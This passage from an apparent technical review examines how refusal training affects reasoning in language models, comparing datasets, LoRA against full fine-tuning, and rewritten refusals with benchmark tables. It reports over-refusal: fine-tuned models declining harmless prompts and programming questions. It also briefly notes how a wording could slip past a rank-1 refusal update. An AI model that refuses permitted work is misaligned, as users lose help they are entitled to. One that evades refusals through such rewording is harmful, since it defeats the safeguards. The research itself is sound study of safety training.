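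|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distillation, 7B | 83.4 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 39.3 | 36.4 |
| GPT-3.5 answers | 79.4 | 33.3 | 62.2 | 14.5 | 95.2 |
| SafeChain | 83.6 | 33.3 | 63.4 | 39.6 | 53.4 |
| DeepSeek distillation, 8B | 86.6 | 16.7 | 45.1 | 40.4 | 46.6 |
| GPT-3.5 answers | 70.0 | 16.7 | 51.2 | 17.4 | 98.1 |
| SafeChain | 83.2 | 43.3 | 54.9 | 40.5 | 62.3 |

Training on the GPT-3.5 answers cut LiveCodeBench scores by more than half, while training on SafeChain left them unchanged. HumanEval scores rose with both datasets. Neither dataset was meant to teach programming, so the models' answers probably became easier to grade. If training on the GPT-3.5 answers had made the models stop thinking, we would expect this difference between the benchmarks, because HumanEval's short exercises need less thought than LiveCodeBench's competition problems.

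The comparison has two weaknesses. The datasets differ in who wrote the answers as well as in whether they contain thoughts. They also produced very different levels of safety, so SafeChain may have degraded reasoning less partly because it changed the models less.

In and colleagues ran a better-matched test. They trained the 7-billion-parameter distillation on refusals with and without their reasoning structure, and compliance with harmful requests fell to about the same level, 4.1% and 3.3%. Average reasoning accuracy fell from 72.6% to 55.8% without the structure but only to 69.8% with it. In the 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 58.1% to 54.1% without the structure and rose to 58.7% with it. Reasoning in the examples therefore prevented most of the loss in the 7-billion-parameter model and a smaller loss in the 8-billion-parameter model.

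This benefit came from very short thoughts. Each harmful example in R1-ACT has one sentence about the task, one about the harm and a fixed closing sentence, so safety data doesn't seem to need long deliberation to protect reasoning. The closing sentence is as repetitive as DirectRefusal's thought, but the first two sentences vary with the request. However, the reasoning structure made over-refusal worse. Before In and colleagues added the 100 harmless examples, the 7-billion-parameter model answered only 22.4% of harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 54.8% after training on refusals without the structure. Adding them raised the share answered to 69.6%, but compliance with harmful requests also rose, to 17.1%.

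Wang, Tu and colleagues also removed the thoughts from STAR-1, but reported only the effect on safety. In reasoning models, the share of safe answers fell from 93.3% to 79.2% with 7 billion parameters and from 90.3% to 54.1% with 1.5 billion. Chat models were safer without the thoughts. Llama-3.1-8B gave 91.4% safe answers after training on the full examples and 97.7% after training on the answers alone. Safety data may therefore work best when its format matches how the model already answers.

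But including reasoning in the examples doesn't guarantee a small loss of reasoning accuracy. SafeChain's examples contain the longest reasoning of the four, yet In and colleagues found that training on all 40,000 of them lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average from 72.6% to 62.0%. Huang and colleagues' SafeChain run and Mao and colleagues' STAR-1 run also lowered reasoning accuracy.

Some of the SafeChain loss may not have been lasting damage. In and colleagues also tested a short instruction asking the model to judge whether a request was harmful before responding. Adding it raised the SafeChain model's average from 62.0% to 70.3% and its AIME score from 16.7% to 46.7%, a gain of nine problems. With the same instruction, the untrained model solved five fewer AIME problems. AIME scores from single runs with a limit of 8,000 tokens per answer can apparently change a great deal for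 reasons unrelated to ability.

Huang and colleagues also used a higher learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁵, than the three groups whose datasets reduced reasoning less. Wang, Tu and colleagues used full fine-tuning at 1 × 10⁻⁵, and Zhang and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁶. In and colleagues used 1 × 10⁻⁵ with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that stores the frozen weights at reduced precision. By the quadratic estimate, the lower learning rates could explain much of the gap, though the runs also differed in batch size and number of steps.

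The source of the text is another possible explanation, as Huang and colleagues suggested for SafeChain. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote the thoughts in STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1, and Zhang and colleagues attribute RealSafe-R1's small reasoning losses to the similarity between those thoughts and the distilled models' own writing. In and colleagues' test shows that the reasoning structure helped, but not whether its content or its familiar form was responsible, because adding a thought to a bare refusal also makes the example more like the model's usual output.

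### Recovering from a bad start

These datasets mostly show reasoning that leads smoothly to a safe answer. A model trained only on such examples may not recover when its reasoning starts badly. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) made four larger DeepSeek distillations continue from the first 200 words of reasoning written by the 1.5-billion-parameter distillation. The average share of safe answers on StrongREJECT fell from 58% to 37%. Flawed openings also led to more mistakes in mathematics.

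Their remedy, called RECAP, uses reinforcement learning to train models to recover from flawed reasoning. Half of the safety prompts come with an opening thought from another model, which begins a plan to help if the prompt is harmful and leans towards refusal if it is harmless. The model continues the thought and writes an answer, and the reward depends only on that answer. Training adjusts only the probabilities of tokens the model wrote, so the model doesn't learn to imitate the flawed opening.

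When Peng and colleagues supplied safe openings instead of flawed ones, the model became less safe than with no openings, presumably because it could earn the reward by following them. Supplying flawed openings for every safety prompt also worked less well than supplying them for some, because the model got no practice in starting its reasoning safely by itself.

The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter distillation. "Ordinary RL" is the same reinforcement learning without supplied openings, and the SFT run used the same training data. The first two columns show the share of safe answers, and the XSTest column shows helpfulness on harmless prompts.

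| Training | StrongREJECT | StrongREJECT, flawed opening | XSTest | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 45.1 | 90.4 | 81.0 | 70.0 |
| STAR-1 | 77.0 | 59.4 | 78.4 | 81.8 | 66.7 |
| SFT | 73.5 | 57.5 | 80.0 | 81.9 | 63.3 |
| Ordinary RL | 96.8 | 79.2 | 78.0 | 82.2 | 66.7 |
| RECAP | 99.7 | 98.7 | 91.9 | 83.6 | 70.0 |

RECAP greatly improved safety without increasing over-refusal or lowering either mathematics score. The 14-billion-parameter model's AIME score was unchanged, and its MATH-500 score rose from 86.4% to 90.0%.

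The mathematics results give little evidence about whether learning to recover protects reasoning. Of the 5,000 training prompts, 3,000 were mathematics problems, so the model practised mathematics throughout. Ordinary RL on the same prompts did almost as well, and its one-problem loss on AIME could easily be chance. The scores also use pass@K, which by the usual definition counts a problem as solved if any of K attempts succeeds, so a model could become less reliable without its score falling much. RECAP is better evidence that safety training can share a stage with reasoning training, as it did in the last stage of DeepSeek-R1.

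### Evidence from production models

Production models provide little direct evidence about the safety tax. The clearest test would compare a model immediately before and after safety training, or a released model with a "helpful-only" version that never had such training. The first step of deliberative alignment produces a reasoning model trained without safety data, which would be a suitable baseline, but OpenAI's announcement does not include that model's reasoning scores.

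DeepSeek-R1's before-and-after scores don't isolate the effect of safety training, because its last stage combined several kinds of training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) introduces a 501-billion-parameter open-weight model from Reflection. The finished model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures describe the balance Reflection reached between refusal and compliance, but not how reaching it affected the model's reasoning.

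*Thomson* (2026) compares models before and after alignment training, though the training aimed to realign them rather than teach refusals. Two models gained roughly 75 points on the target behaviour, while their average accuracy over 18 capability benchmarks changed by at most a point. Refusals of unsafe requests fell by 0.8 points. Large changes in behaviour therefore need not reduce general ability much, although the average could hide a loss in mathematics.

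Sun and colleagues applied their SAVeR² method to models of up to 671 billion parameters, the size of the full DeepSeek-R1, and reported no loss of general reasoning. They first used SFT on examples that assess a request, explain any harmful intent, refuse and suggest a safe alternative. They then used reinforcement learning on safety, mathematics and code together, with gradient projection to protect reasoning, so we can't credit the result to the reasoning in the examples alone.

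## Small updates: the same refusals trained with LoRA

Full fine-tuning on DirectRefusal, which can change every weight, lowered s1.1-32B's reasoning scores by an average of 31 points. In *LoRA Is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) used the same dataset, including the one-sentence thought, to train DeepSeek distillations of 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, once with full fine-tuning and once with LoRA. LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and left their reasoning close to its original level.

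Their default LoRA correction had rank 1 and covered only the MLP layers, the parts of the network that process each token separately. Full fine-tuning and LoRA both used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the same as Huang and colleagues. Full fine-tuning ran for five passes through the data and LoRA for ten, with a test after every pass. The safety score was the share of StrongREJECT requests whose answers the moderation model Llama Guard 3 classified as safe. The reasoning tests were AIME 2024, GPQA, and two sets of short Python exercises, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Each reasoning score averages eight answers per question, and each answer could run to 32,768 tokens, so chance and truncation should matter less here than in most of the earlier experiments.

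At 7 billion parameters, the best LoRA checkpoints scored higher than the original model on every reasoning test and about three points lower on safety than full fine-tuning. Choosing the best of ten checkpoints by their scores on the test questions slightly inflates LoRA's results, so the apparent gains are probably noise. At 14 billion parameters, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on safety but lost a little accuracy, including on both coding tests. The 8-billion-parameter model lost some accuracy too, on AIME.

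Some of the performance loss that LoRA avoided came from refusals. Xue and Mirzasoleiman report that the fully fine-tuned models often refused to answer programming questions. The standard test software masks these refusals because it begins every answer with a sentence announcing a Python script. With that opening, a model that would have refused writes code instead, and a reasoning model skips its reasoning, so Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed it. They suspect the opening also explains why HumanEval scores rose after safety training in *SafeChain*.

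### How many directions a refusal needs

The reason for trying LoRA was a measurement of what full fine-tuning does to the weights. Any matrix is a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction of its input and writes one direction of its output. The strength of piece i is its singular value σ_i, with σ₁ the largest. The stable rank of a matrix M is

$$\text{srank}(M) = \frac{\lVert M \rVert_F^2}{\lVert M \rVert_2^2} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

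A matrix with 50 equally strong pieces has a stable rank of 50. A matrix with one piece of strength 10 and a hundred of strength 1 has an ordinary rank of 101 but a stable rank of only 2, because the first piece accounts for half of the total squared strength.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman subtracted the original weights of the 14-billion-parameter model from the fully fine-tuned ones and found that the difference had a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers. In a typical layer, the strongest component therefore made up only 1% to 2.5% of the update's squared size. A random change to a 5,120 × 5,120 matrix would have a stable rank of nearly 1,300, so the updates were still far from random.

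Refusing seems to need much less. Researchers had already found that a single direction in a chat model's activations can control whether it refuses. A rank-1 LoRA update can exploit such a direction, because its effect on an input x is

$$\Delta W x = \alpha \, b \, (a \cdot x)$$

where a and b are the two vectors that LoRA learns and α is a fixed constant (for rank r, the multiplier is α/r). If a matches a direction that signals harm and b one that leads to refusal, a harmful request triggers the refusal. A mathematics problem with little of a in it passes through almost unchanged. Xue and Mirzasoleiman conjectured that full fine-tuning makes many further changes that refusal does not need, and that these interfere with reasoning.

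The stable rank alone does not establish this, because the damage could come from the few strongest pieces of the update rather than the long tail. One could test this by keeping only the strongest pieces of the full update and evaluating the model again.

Low rank does not make the update selective either. DirectRefusal contains only harmful questions, so an update that made the model refuse every input would fit the data just as well, and rank 1 is enough for that too. The models still answered mathematics problems after training, but nothing in the method guarantees this.

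### Rank, matrices and layers

Xue and Mirzasoleiman then varied the LoRA settings on the 14-billion-parameter model. Reasoning accuracy generally declined as the rank rose, though only slightly between 1 and 8. Safety fell noticeably between ranks 4 and 64 and was higher again with full fine-tuning. Rank 1 gave the best trade-off on AIME and nearly the best on GPQA.

Adding LoRA to the attention layers brought no clear benefit. Within an MLP layer, the Qwen models have three weight matrices:

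$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\bigl(\text{swish}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\bigr)$$

The layer multiplies its input by the up and gate matrices separately. It passes the gate result through swish, a smooth threshold function, and multiplies it entry by entry with the up result. The down matrix then maps the product back to the input's size. Training the up matrices alone did about as well as training all three, and better on the coding tests. Training only the gate matrices or only the down matrices did worse. Xue and Mirzasoleiman do not know why the choice of matrix matters.

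The model has 48 layers. Training the up matrices in layers 17 to 32 matched training them in all layers on AIME and GPQA and fell slightly short on code, while training 16 earlier or 16 later layers gave a clearly worse trade-off. At rank 1, the middle-layer version trains only about 300,000 parameters, for a model with 14 billion. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2025) also used LoRA on a few layers, and reports much better safety in four reasoning models without a loss of reasoning. According to the paper, reasoning training masks a model's earlier safety mechanisms without removing them, which would help explain why such a small correction is enough.

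### A linear model of the damage

The January 2026 revision of the study adds a theory. It replaces the network with one matrix W that learns by linear regression, first a base task (reasoning) and then a fine-tuning task (safety). In each task, the input consists of a signal of strength s, which lies in a subspace V, and noise of strength σ in all the other directions. The correct output depends only on the signal, through a matrix Θ. The expected squared error is then

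$$L(W) = s^2 \lVert P_V (W - \Theta) \rVert_F^2 + \sigma^2 \lVert P_{V^\perp} W \rVert_F^2$$

where P_V selects the part of the matrix that reads V, and P_{V⊥} selects the rest. The first term counts mistakes on the signal. The second counts whatever the model outputs in response to noise.

The theory makes these assumptions:

- The reasoning signal and the safety signal lie in orthogonal subspaces.
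- The noise is weak compared with the signals.
- Learning even the weakest part of the safety task lowers the safety loss more than silencing the strongest part of the reasoning weights would.
- A matrix of zeros, which answers nothing, has the same loss C on both tasks.

Write L_R and L_S for the reasoning and safety losses after safety training, k for the rank of the safety solution Θ_S, and d_R and d_S for the intrinsic dimensions of the two solutions. The intrinsic dimension is the stable rank formula applied to Θ. The first theorem covers full fine-tuning:

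$$L_S = 0, \qquad L_R \ge C$$

Full fine-tuning learns safety perfectly and does at least as badly on reasoning as a matrix of zeros. The second theorem covers LoRA with too low a rank r, which cannot learn safety properly:

$$L_S \ge C \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{r}{d_S}\right)$$

The third covers LoRA with sufficient rank, r ≥ k. Up to terms that vanish with the noise,

$$L_S \approx 0, \qquad L_R \le C \, \frac{r-k}{d_R}$$

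The damage comes from noise during safety training. Some of this noise falls on the directions that the reasoning weights act on, so those weights add error to the safety task, and the best solution for safety alone removes them. Full fine-tuning can remove them all, but LoRA can change only r directions. It uses the first k for safety, which leaves r − k for removing the strongest reasoning directions.

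Suppose that reasoning uses 100 equally strong directions (d_R = 100) and refusing needs one (k = 1).

| LoRA rank | Excess rank | Reasoning loss, as a share of C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | About 0% |
| 5 | 4 | 4% |
| 17 | 16 | 16% |
| 65 | 64 | 64% |
| 101 | 100 | 100% |

A base task that depends on a few dominant directions is more fragile. If its singular values are 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, their squares add up to 8 and the intrinsic dimension is 8/4 = 2. A single unit of excess rank then deletes the strongest direction, which accounts for half of the task.

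The theorems depend heavily on the assumption that the signals are orthogonal. It guarantees that Θ_R + Θ_S performs both tasks almost perfectly, so a solution without a safety tax exists, and the theorems only establish which method finds it. If both tasks instead used the same direction, and reasoning needed an output of +1 where safety needed −1, no matrix could satisfy both, and a rank-1 update that learned safety would reverse the reasoning output. DirectRefusal may well contain such a conflict, since it teaches the model to stop after one sentence at the point where a mathematics problem requires it to keep thinking.

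The first theorem also describes training that has run to completion, which can take a very long time. With signals of strength 1, noise with σ² = 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.25, each step of full fine-tuning halves the remaining error in the safety weights but shrinks the reasoning weights by only 0.005%. After 20 steps, the safety error is about a millionth of its initial size, and the reasoning weights are still at 99.9% of theirs. Halving the reasoning weights would take about 14,000 steps. In this model, reasoning would barely decline if full fine-tuning stopped once it had taught refusal. The real models lost much of their reasoning ability within five passes through a small dataset, so something faster than noise must have damaged them.

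### Larger updates that did less harm

In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison on three chat models. The safety data were 4,000 jailbreak prompts, each with a safe answer. The table's first column of figures gives the share of WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded, so lower is safer.

| Model and training | WildJailbreak | MMLU | MATH-500 | HumanEval |
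|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before safety training | 40.1 | 70.4 | 71.2 | 80.9 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.1 | 67.2 | 60.4 | 79.7 |
| LoRA | 7.8 | 69.5 | 70.2 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before safety training | 18.3 | 54.5 | 45.8 | 68.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.1 | 9.3 | 32.6 | 66.3 |
| LoRA | 0.5 | 53.5 | 45.6 | 68.4 |
| Mistral-7B, before safety training | 56.7 | 56.8 | 10.0 | 40.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.0 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 39.0 |
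| LoRA | 7.2 | 53.4 | 12.6 | 40.2 |

LoRA kept MATH-500 scores within a point of their starting values on Qwen and Llama, while full fine-tuning lowered them by 11 and 13 points. Adding 12,000 general examples to full fine-tuning still left Qwen 10 points below its starting score and easier to jailbreak than the LoRA version.

Lost knowledge can't explain the MMLU scores of 9.3% and 6.3%, because guessing among four options would yield 25%. Mou and colleagues read some of the outputs and found that the fully fine-tuned models often refused harmless requests. Here too, much of what LoRA prevented was over-refusal.

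Surprisingly, LoRA moved the weights further than full fine-tuning did in most layers. Yet it changed the model's internal activations less on harmless inputs and more on jailbreaks. The direction of the update evidently mattered as well as its size.

Mou and colleagues compared the eight strongest input directions of each update with those of the corresponding original matrix, computing the cosine between every pair. Among the most similar matrices, the largest cosine was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. In 4,096 dimensions, the largest of that many random cosines would be around 0.06, so the LoRA directions were barely more similar to the original ones than random directions would be. They conclude that LoRA puts safety in a separate subspace, where it cannot interfere with other abilities.

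That conclusion is too strong, because the matrix acts on thousands of directions. An update can avoid those eight and still disturb others that the model needs to write a proof or a program. Xue and Mirzasoleiman made similar measurements on their 14-billion-parameter model, using the top 16 directions and two measures of overlap with the whole matrix. LoRA updates overlapped less with the original weights in most cases, but sometimes only slightly.

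They also tried to reduce the overlap further. They penalized overlap during training, but changing the penalty's strength had little effect. Removing the update's overlap with the 64 strongest directions after training lowered safety, so they scaled up the rest of the update by as much as 25%. The resulting model did better than ordinary LoRA on AIME and GPQA, slightly better on MBPP+, and slightly worse on HumanEval+. If overlap with the dominant directions caused most of the remaining loss in reasoning, removing it should have brought a clearer improvement.

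Low rank alone did not protect the chat models' general abilities either. When Mou and colleagues used LoRA to train Llama on 4,000 examples of finance or programming, its general abilities suffered more than with the safety data, and the updates overlapped more with the original weights. Refusal may be easier to add than knowledge of finance.

### LoRA runs that lost a great deal

Xue and Mirzasoleiman report that their recipe failed on Qwen2-1.5B, a small model without reasoning training. Sun and colleagues report the larger losses. They used LoRA as another baseline when they retested data mixing and weight averaging, and in some runs they followed SFT on the refusals with DPO. StrongREJECT scores are higher for safer models.

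| Model and training | StrongREJECT | GPQA | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before safety training | 56.6 | 22.9 | 71.1 | 67.3 |
| SFT, full fine-tuning | 97.3 | 24.6 | 70.0 | 57.1 |
| SFT, LoRA | 96.6 | 24.9 | 69.1 | 51.2 |
| SFT then DPO, full fine-tuning | 99.9 | 26.9 | 69.0 | 43.3 |
| SFT then DPO, LoRA | 99.9 | 10.3 | 61.2 | 16.8 |
| Qwen, before safety training | 44.8 | 34.2 | 73.5 | 64.3 |
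| SFT, full fine-tuning | 90.5 | 34.2 | 72.0 | 57.3 |
| SFT, LoRA | 95.5 | 32.8 | 71.5 | 51.4 |
| SFT then DPO, full fine-tuning | 95.5 | 31.0 | 72.1 | 51.9 |
| SFT then DPO, LoRA | 100.0 | 21.0 | 64.8 | 29.4 |

With SFT followed by DPO, LoRA cut Llama's score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, from 67.3% to 16.8%, far below its score with full fine-tuning. Llama's GPQA score was 10.3%, well below guessing, so the model must often have refused or failed to choose an option. A low-rank update can therefore still cause indiscriminate refusal. When DPO was the only stage, Llama scored higher on IFEval with LoRA than with full fine-tuning (59.0% against 41.2%), but it was also less safe.

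These are chat models, and none of the tests in the table measures long mathematical reasoning. But LoRA has also failed to protect a reasoning model. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation lost 17 points when In and colleagues used QLoRA to train it on refusals without a reasoning structure, whereas most of Lee and colleagues' LoRA runs on DirectRefusal lost little.

### Low rank or a gentler update

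The learning rates go a long way towards explaining why these studies disagree.

| Study | Rate, full fine-tuning | Rate, LoRA | Method that lost more ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and Mirzasoleiman | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Full fine-tuning |
| Xie and colleagues | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | Full fine-tuning |
| Sun and colleagues, SFT then DPO | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | LoRA |

Full fine-tuning did badly at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and much better at 1 × 10⁻⁶, while LoRA did well at 5 × 10⁻⁵ and badly at 1 × 10⁻⁴. In Xie and colleagues' run at 1 × 10⁻⁵, ordinary LoRA training on DirectRefusal left both safety and reasoning almost unchanged, so it preserved reasoning only because the training had almost no effect. The models and data differ across the three studies, and a given rate doesn't mean the same thing for the two methods, because LoRA multiplies two trained matrices. Even so, comparing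 the methods at a single rate is partly a comparison of how much each one changes the model.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman used one learning rate throughout, and it was high for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning at 1 × 10⁻⁵ would have been a fairer comparison with LoRA. At that rate, full fine-tuning on STAR-1 lowered the scores of DeepSeek distillations by at most three points, though the reasoning in STAR-1's examples may have helped limit the loss.

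Mou and colleagues' LoRA updates were mostly larger, which does not fit the simplest version of the rival explanation, that LoRA moves the weights less. A more careful version could still be right, because under the quadratic estimate of forgetting, a long step along flat directions can do less damage than a short step along a sharply curved one. LoRA shifted activations on harmless inputs less, which suggests that it took the long, flat kind of step. It remains unclear whether the low rank caused this.

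The experiments on rank don't settle the matter, because changing the rank changes more than the number of directions. Xue and Mirzasoleiman set α to 16, so the multiplier α/r falls from 16 at rank 1 to 0.25 at rank 64. This could have weakened the training at high ranks, which would explain why safety fell. They suspect that intermediate ranks are harder to optimise. The linear theory does not predict the fall under either explanation, since in that theory the safety loss never increases with rank.

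Reasoning also got worse at high ranks, even though the multiplier was smaller there, which is the best evidence that rank itself matters. Mou and colleagues found roughly the opposite on chat models, where very low ranks did slightly more damage to general abilities. If they also kept α fixed, their lowest ranks had the largest multipliers, and the size of the update would explain their result better than its rank.

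Two tests that need little compute could distinguish between the explanations. One is to average the fully fine-tuned weights with the original ones until the model is as safe as the LoRA version, and then compare their reasoning. If the two models reason equally well, LoRA helps only by making the update smaller. The other is to cut the full update down to rank 1 and rescale it to its original size. If reasoning recovers while the model still refuses, the extra directions caused the damage. Until someone runs such tests, the safest reading is that rank-1 LoRA at a moderate learning rate works well for these DeepSeek distillations, and that the moderate rate may matter as much as the rank.

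### Whether the refusals survive jailbreaks

Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested plainly worded harmful requests and left jailbreaks out of scope. That omission matters because a model can learn to refuse obvious requests with a very small change, and a disguised request might not activate the direction that the change depends on. In the rank-1 formula, an attacker only needs a wording that keeps a · x small.

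Xie and colleagues found that full fine-tuning on DirectRefusal also made s1.1-7B safer on disguised requests, raising its share of safe answers on WildJailbreak from 48.8% to 98.8%. But the model refused so many harmless requests that it would stop most attacks even if it couldn't distinguish them from harmless requests. A LoRA version that still answers programming questions may have lost some of that accidental protection.

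Mou and colleagues' LoRA models resisted most attacks, including types missing from the training data, though attacks on Qwen and Mistral still succeeded 7% to 8% of the time, but almost never after full fine-tuning. Mou and colleagues also divided 15 types of jailbreak into three groups and trained on one group after another. The success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on Qwen fell from 40.1% to 32.6%, 21.7% and finally 14.6%, while its MATH-500 score fell by one point. The training data included jailbreaks, so the results show that models trained with LoRA can learn resistance from suitable examples, which DirectRefusal does not contain.

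Sun and colleagues' data are closer to DirectRefusal because they pair harmful prompts with refusals. Their StrongREJECT scores include two attacks, one in which another model repeatedly rewords the request and one that uses persuasion. After SFT with LoRA, Llama scored 96.6 and Qwen 95.5, about as high as after full fine-tuning or higher. This suggests that refusals trained with LoRA can withstand some rewording, at least in chat models and at a learning rate that also lowered IFEval scores by 13 to 16 points. It is still unknown whether a rank-1 update small enough to preserve a reasoning model's mathematical ability would withstand these attacks as well.

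## Safety examples in the model's own words

Besides using LoRA to limit how the weights can change, developers can choose examples that require smaller changes. In SFT, tokens that the model finds less likely produce larger gradients. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's raw score is p − 1. The gradient's magnitude is therefore 0.35 for a token at 65% and 0.86 for a token at 14%. Text from another model usually contains more unlikely tokens than the model's own text, a difference researchers call the distribution gap.

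Huang and colleagues had already suggested that a small gap explained why SafeChain did so little harm to a model distilled from DeepSeek. In early 2026, two groups applied the idea. Xie and colleagues had the model rewrite existing refusals before training on them, and Lee and colleagues had it write refusals from scratch.

### Rewriting existing refusals

Xie and colleagues call their method Distribution-Grounded Refinement (DGR). Before safety training, the model is told to rewrite each thought and each answer from an existing dataset, one at a time, in its own words. A program then rejects any rewrite that exceeds 5,000 tokens or contains words such as "rephrase", which suggest that the model was commenting on the task instead of doing it. The original text replaces any rejected rewrite, and ordinary SFT follows.

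The table gives results for s1.1-7B with full fine-tuning. Reasoning is the average accuracy on GPQA Diamond, MATH-500, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. Safety is the average share of safe answers on three sets of harmful requests.

| Training data | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten | Safety, original text | Safety, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | – | 38.3 | – |
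| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |

Rewriting recovered 77% of the reasoning loss with DirectRefusal, 58% with R1-ACT and 20% with STAR-1, and safety fell very little. The small gain on STAR-1 fits the hypothesis. DeepSeek-R1 wrote STAR-1's thoughts, and s1.1 learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's chains, so there was less of a gap between the examples and the model's own words. But this model lost 17 points when trained on the original STAR-1, so something other than the gap must have caused much of that loss. The learning rate is an obvious candidate, since it was five times the rate that STAR-1's creators used.

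Some of the lost points came from missing or unusable answers. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing should score about 10%, yet the model scored 4.3% after training on R1-ACT and 7.6% after training on the rewritten STAR-1. R1-ACT's refusals end with an empty answer, which may have taught the model to leave other answers empty. But the rewritten refusals also had empty answers, and the model scored 18.9% with them.

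On s1.1-32B, more than half of the 13 points that rewriting DirectRefusal saved came from GSM8K, where accuracy fell from 94.1% to 58.1% with the original version but only to 88.3% with the rewritten one. A model that can solve competition problems is unlikely to have forgotten grade-school arithmetic, so rewriting probably restored the habit of working problems out more than it restored any skill. The model solved six of 30 AIME problems with either version. Rewriting also reduced safety here, lowering the share of safe answers to WildJailbreak's disguised requests from 91.6% to 82.0%.

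The best result in the study came from combining rewriting with QLoRA. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 98.7% on safety and 59.2% on reasoning, slightly above its starting point. The comparison run with the original DirectRefusal text barely changed the model's scores. Its results on all three safety tests match the untrained model's to the last decimal, so the test may have left out the trained correction. That run is not a usable baseline, so one can't tell how much of the good result came from the rewriting and how much from the smaller update.

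### What else rewriting changed

Xie and colleagues also ran two experiments to connect the gap with the loss of accuracy. In the first, described earlier, accuracy fell as they added more of the original DirectRefusal examples. In the second, they kept the total at 600 examples and raised the rewritten share from none to all, and accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. Because 66.4% is higher than the untrained model's average of 57.8%, the second experiment may use a different set of benchmarks, so only the direction of the change is reliable.

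In both experiments, accuracy rose and fell with the similarity between the fine-tuned model's answers to MATH-500 problems and the original model's answers. Xie and colleagues conclude that the distribution shift is a primary cause of the accuracy loss. But they measured similarity after training, and a model that has begun to refuse math problems, or to answer them without thinking, will both get them wrong and write very different text. In that case, low similarity is another symptom of the damage. To test whether the shift causes the loss, one would measure the probability the original model assigns to the training text and see whether it predicts the loss.

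The rewriting experiment is an intervention, so it shows that changing the text can prevent much of the damage. It's less clear which change mattered. Rewriting helped most on DirectRefusal and R1-ACT, which repeat a fixed sentence in every harmful example, and least on STAR-1, which does not. That pattern would also appear if the repetition caused the damage and any paraphrase would have fixed it, even one the model didn't write.

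The published samples give another reason to doubt that reasoning recovers because the safety examples are in the model's own words. The original STAR-1 thought about breaking into a gun safe begins with "Okay, so the user is asking" and works towards a refusal, much as s1.1 would think about a problem. The rewritten version is a short official summary with headings for the decision and the response plan, and the rewritten R1-ACT samples are similarly formal. The model wrote this text by paraphrasing a passage it was given, and the rewriting prompt did not include the user's question. The same model may still be unlikely to produce such text when thinking about a request. A useful control would have a different model paraphrase the same refusals, with the same variety and length. If reasoning recovered just as well, authorship would not be the explanation.

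### Ten examples are enough to trigger refusals

The number of examples affects safety far less than it affects reasoning. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on ten original examples from each dataset. The last column below is the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that the model answered.

| Training data | Examples | Safety | Harmful answers, BeaverTails | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
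| None | 0 | 38.3 | 55.1 | 100.0 |
| DirectRefusal | 10 | 89.3 | 5.7 | 51.8 |
| DirectRefusal | 1,000 | 99.5 | 1.2 | 49.8 |
| STAR-1 | 10 | 98.2 | 3.1 | 30.2 |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 98.4 | 17.1 | 49.2 |
| R1-ACT | 10 | 88.4 | 28.8 | 43.8 |
| R1-ACT | 959 | 98.4 | 40.0 | 81.2 |

Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that safety training activates knowledge the model already has. Ten examples can't teach a model what is dangerous, but they can teach it to refuse more. After training on ten examples, the models also refused roughly half to two thirds of the harmless prompts. The ten R1-ACT examples were all harmful, whereas the full dataset includes 100 harmless ones, and the model trained on the full set answered nearly twice as many harmless prompts. So the models learned to refuse very quickly, but needed more varied data to learn which prompts to answer.

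The ten-example models have no reasoning scores. But with 100 examples of DirectRefusal in its original wording, accuracy was still 56.6%, about a point below the untrained model, so that amount of text from another author did very little damage. Any harm from the gap seems to build up over many training steps, so a developer could avoid much of it by stopping early if over-refusal were not a concern.

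### Refusals that the model writes itself

Lee and colleagues' method, ThinkSafe, trains a model on its own responses to the SafeChain prompts, so it needs no existing refusals. Before each harmful prompt, it adds an instruction saying that the prompt is harmful and that the model should refuse, and the model then writes a thought and an answer. The model answers harmless prompts without the instruction. Llama Guard 3 discards whatever it classifies as unsafe, and the model trains on the rest by SFT with the instruction removed. This is close to Askell and colleagues' context distillation, with a filter added.

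The argument for the method uses the KL divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over possible answers y, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \ln \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

It is zero when P and Q are the same and grows as P gives more probability to answers that are unlikely under Q. It is measured in nats.

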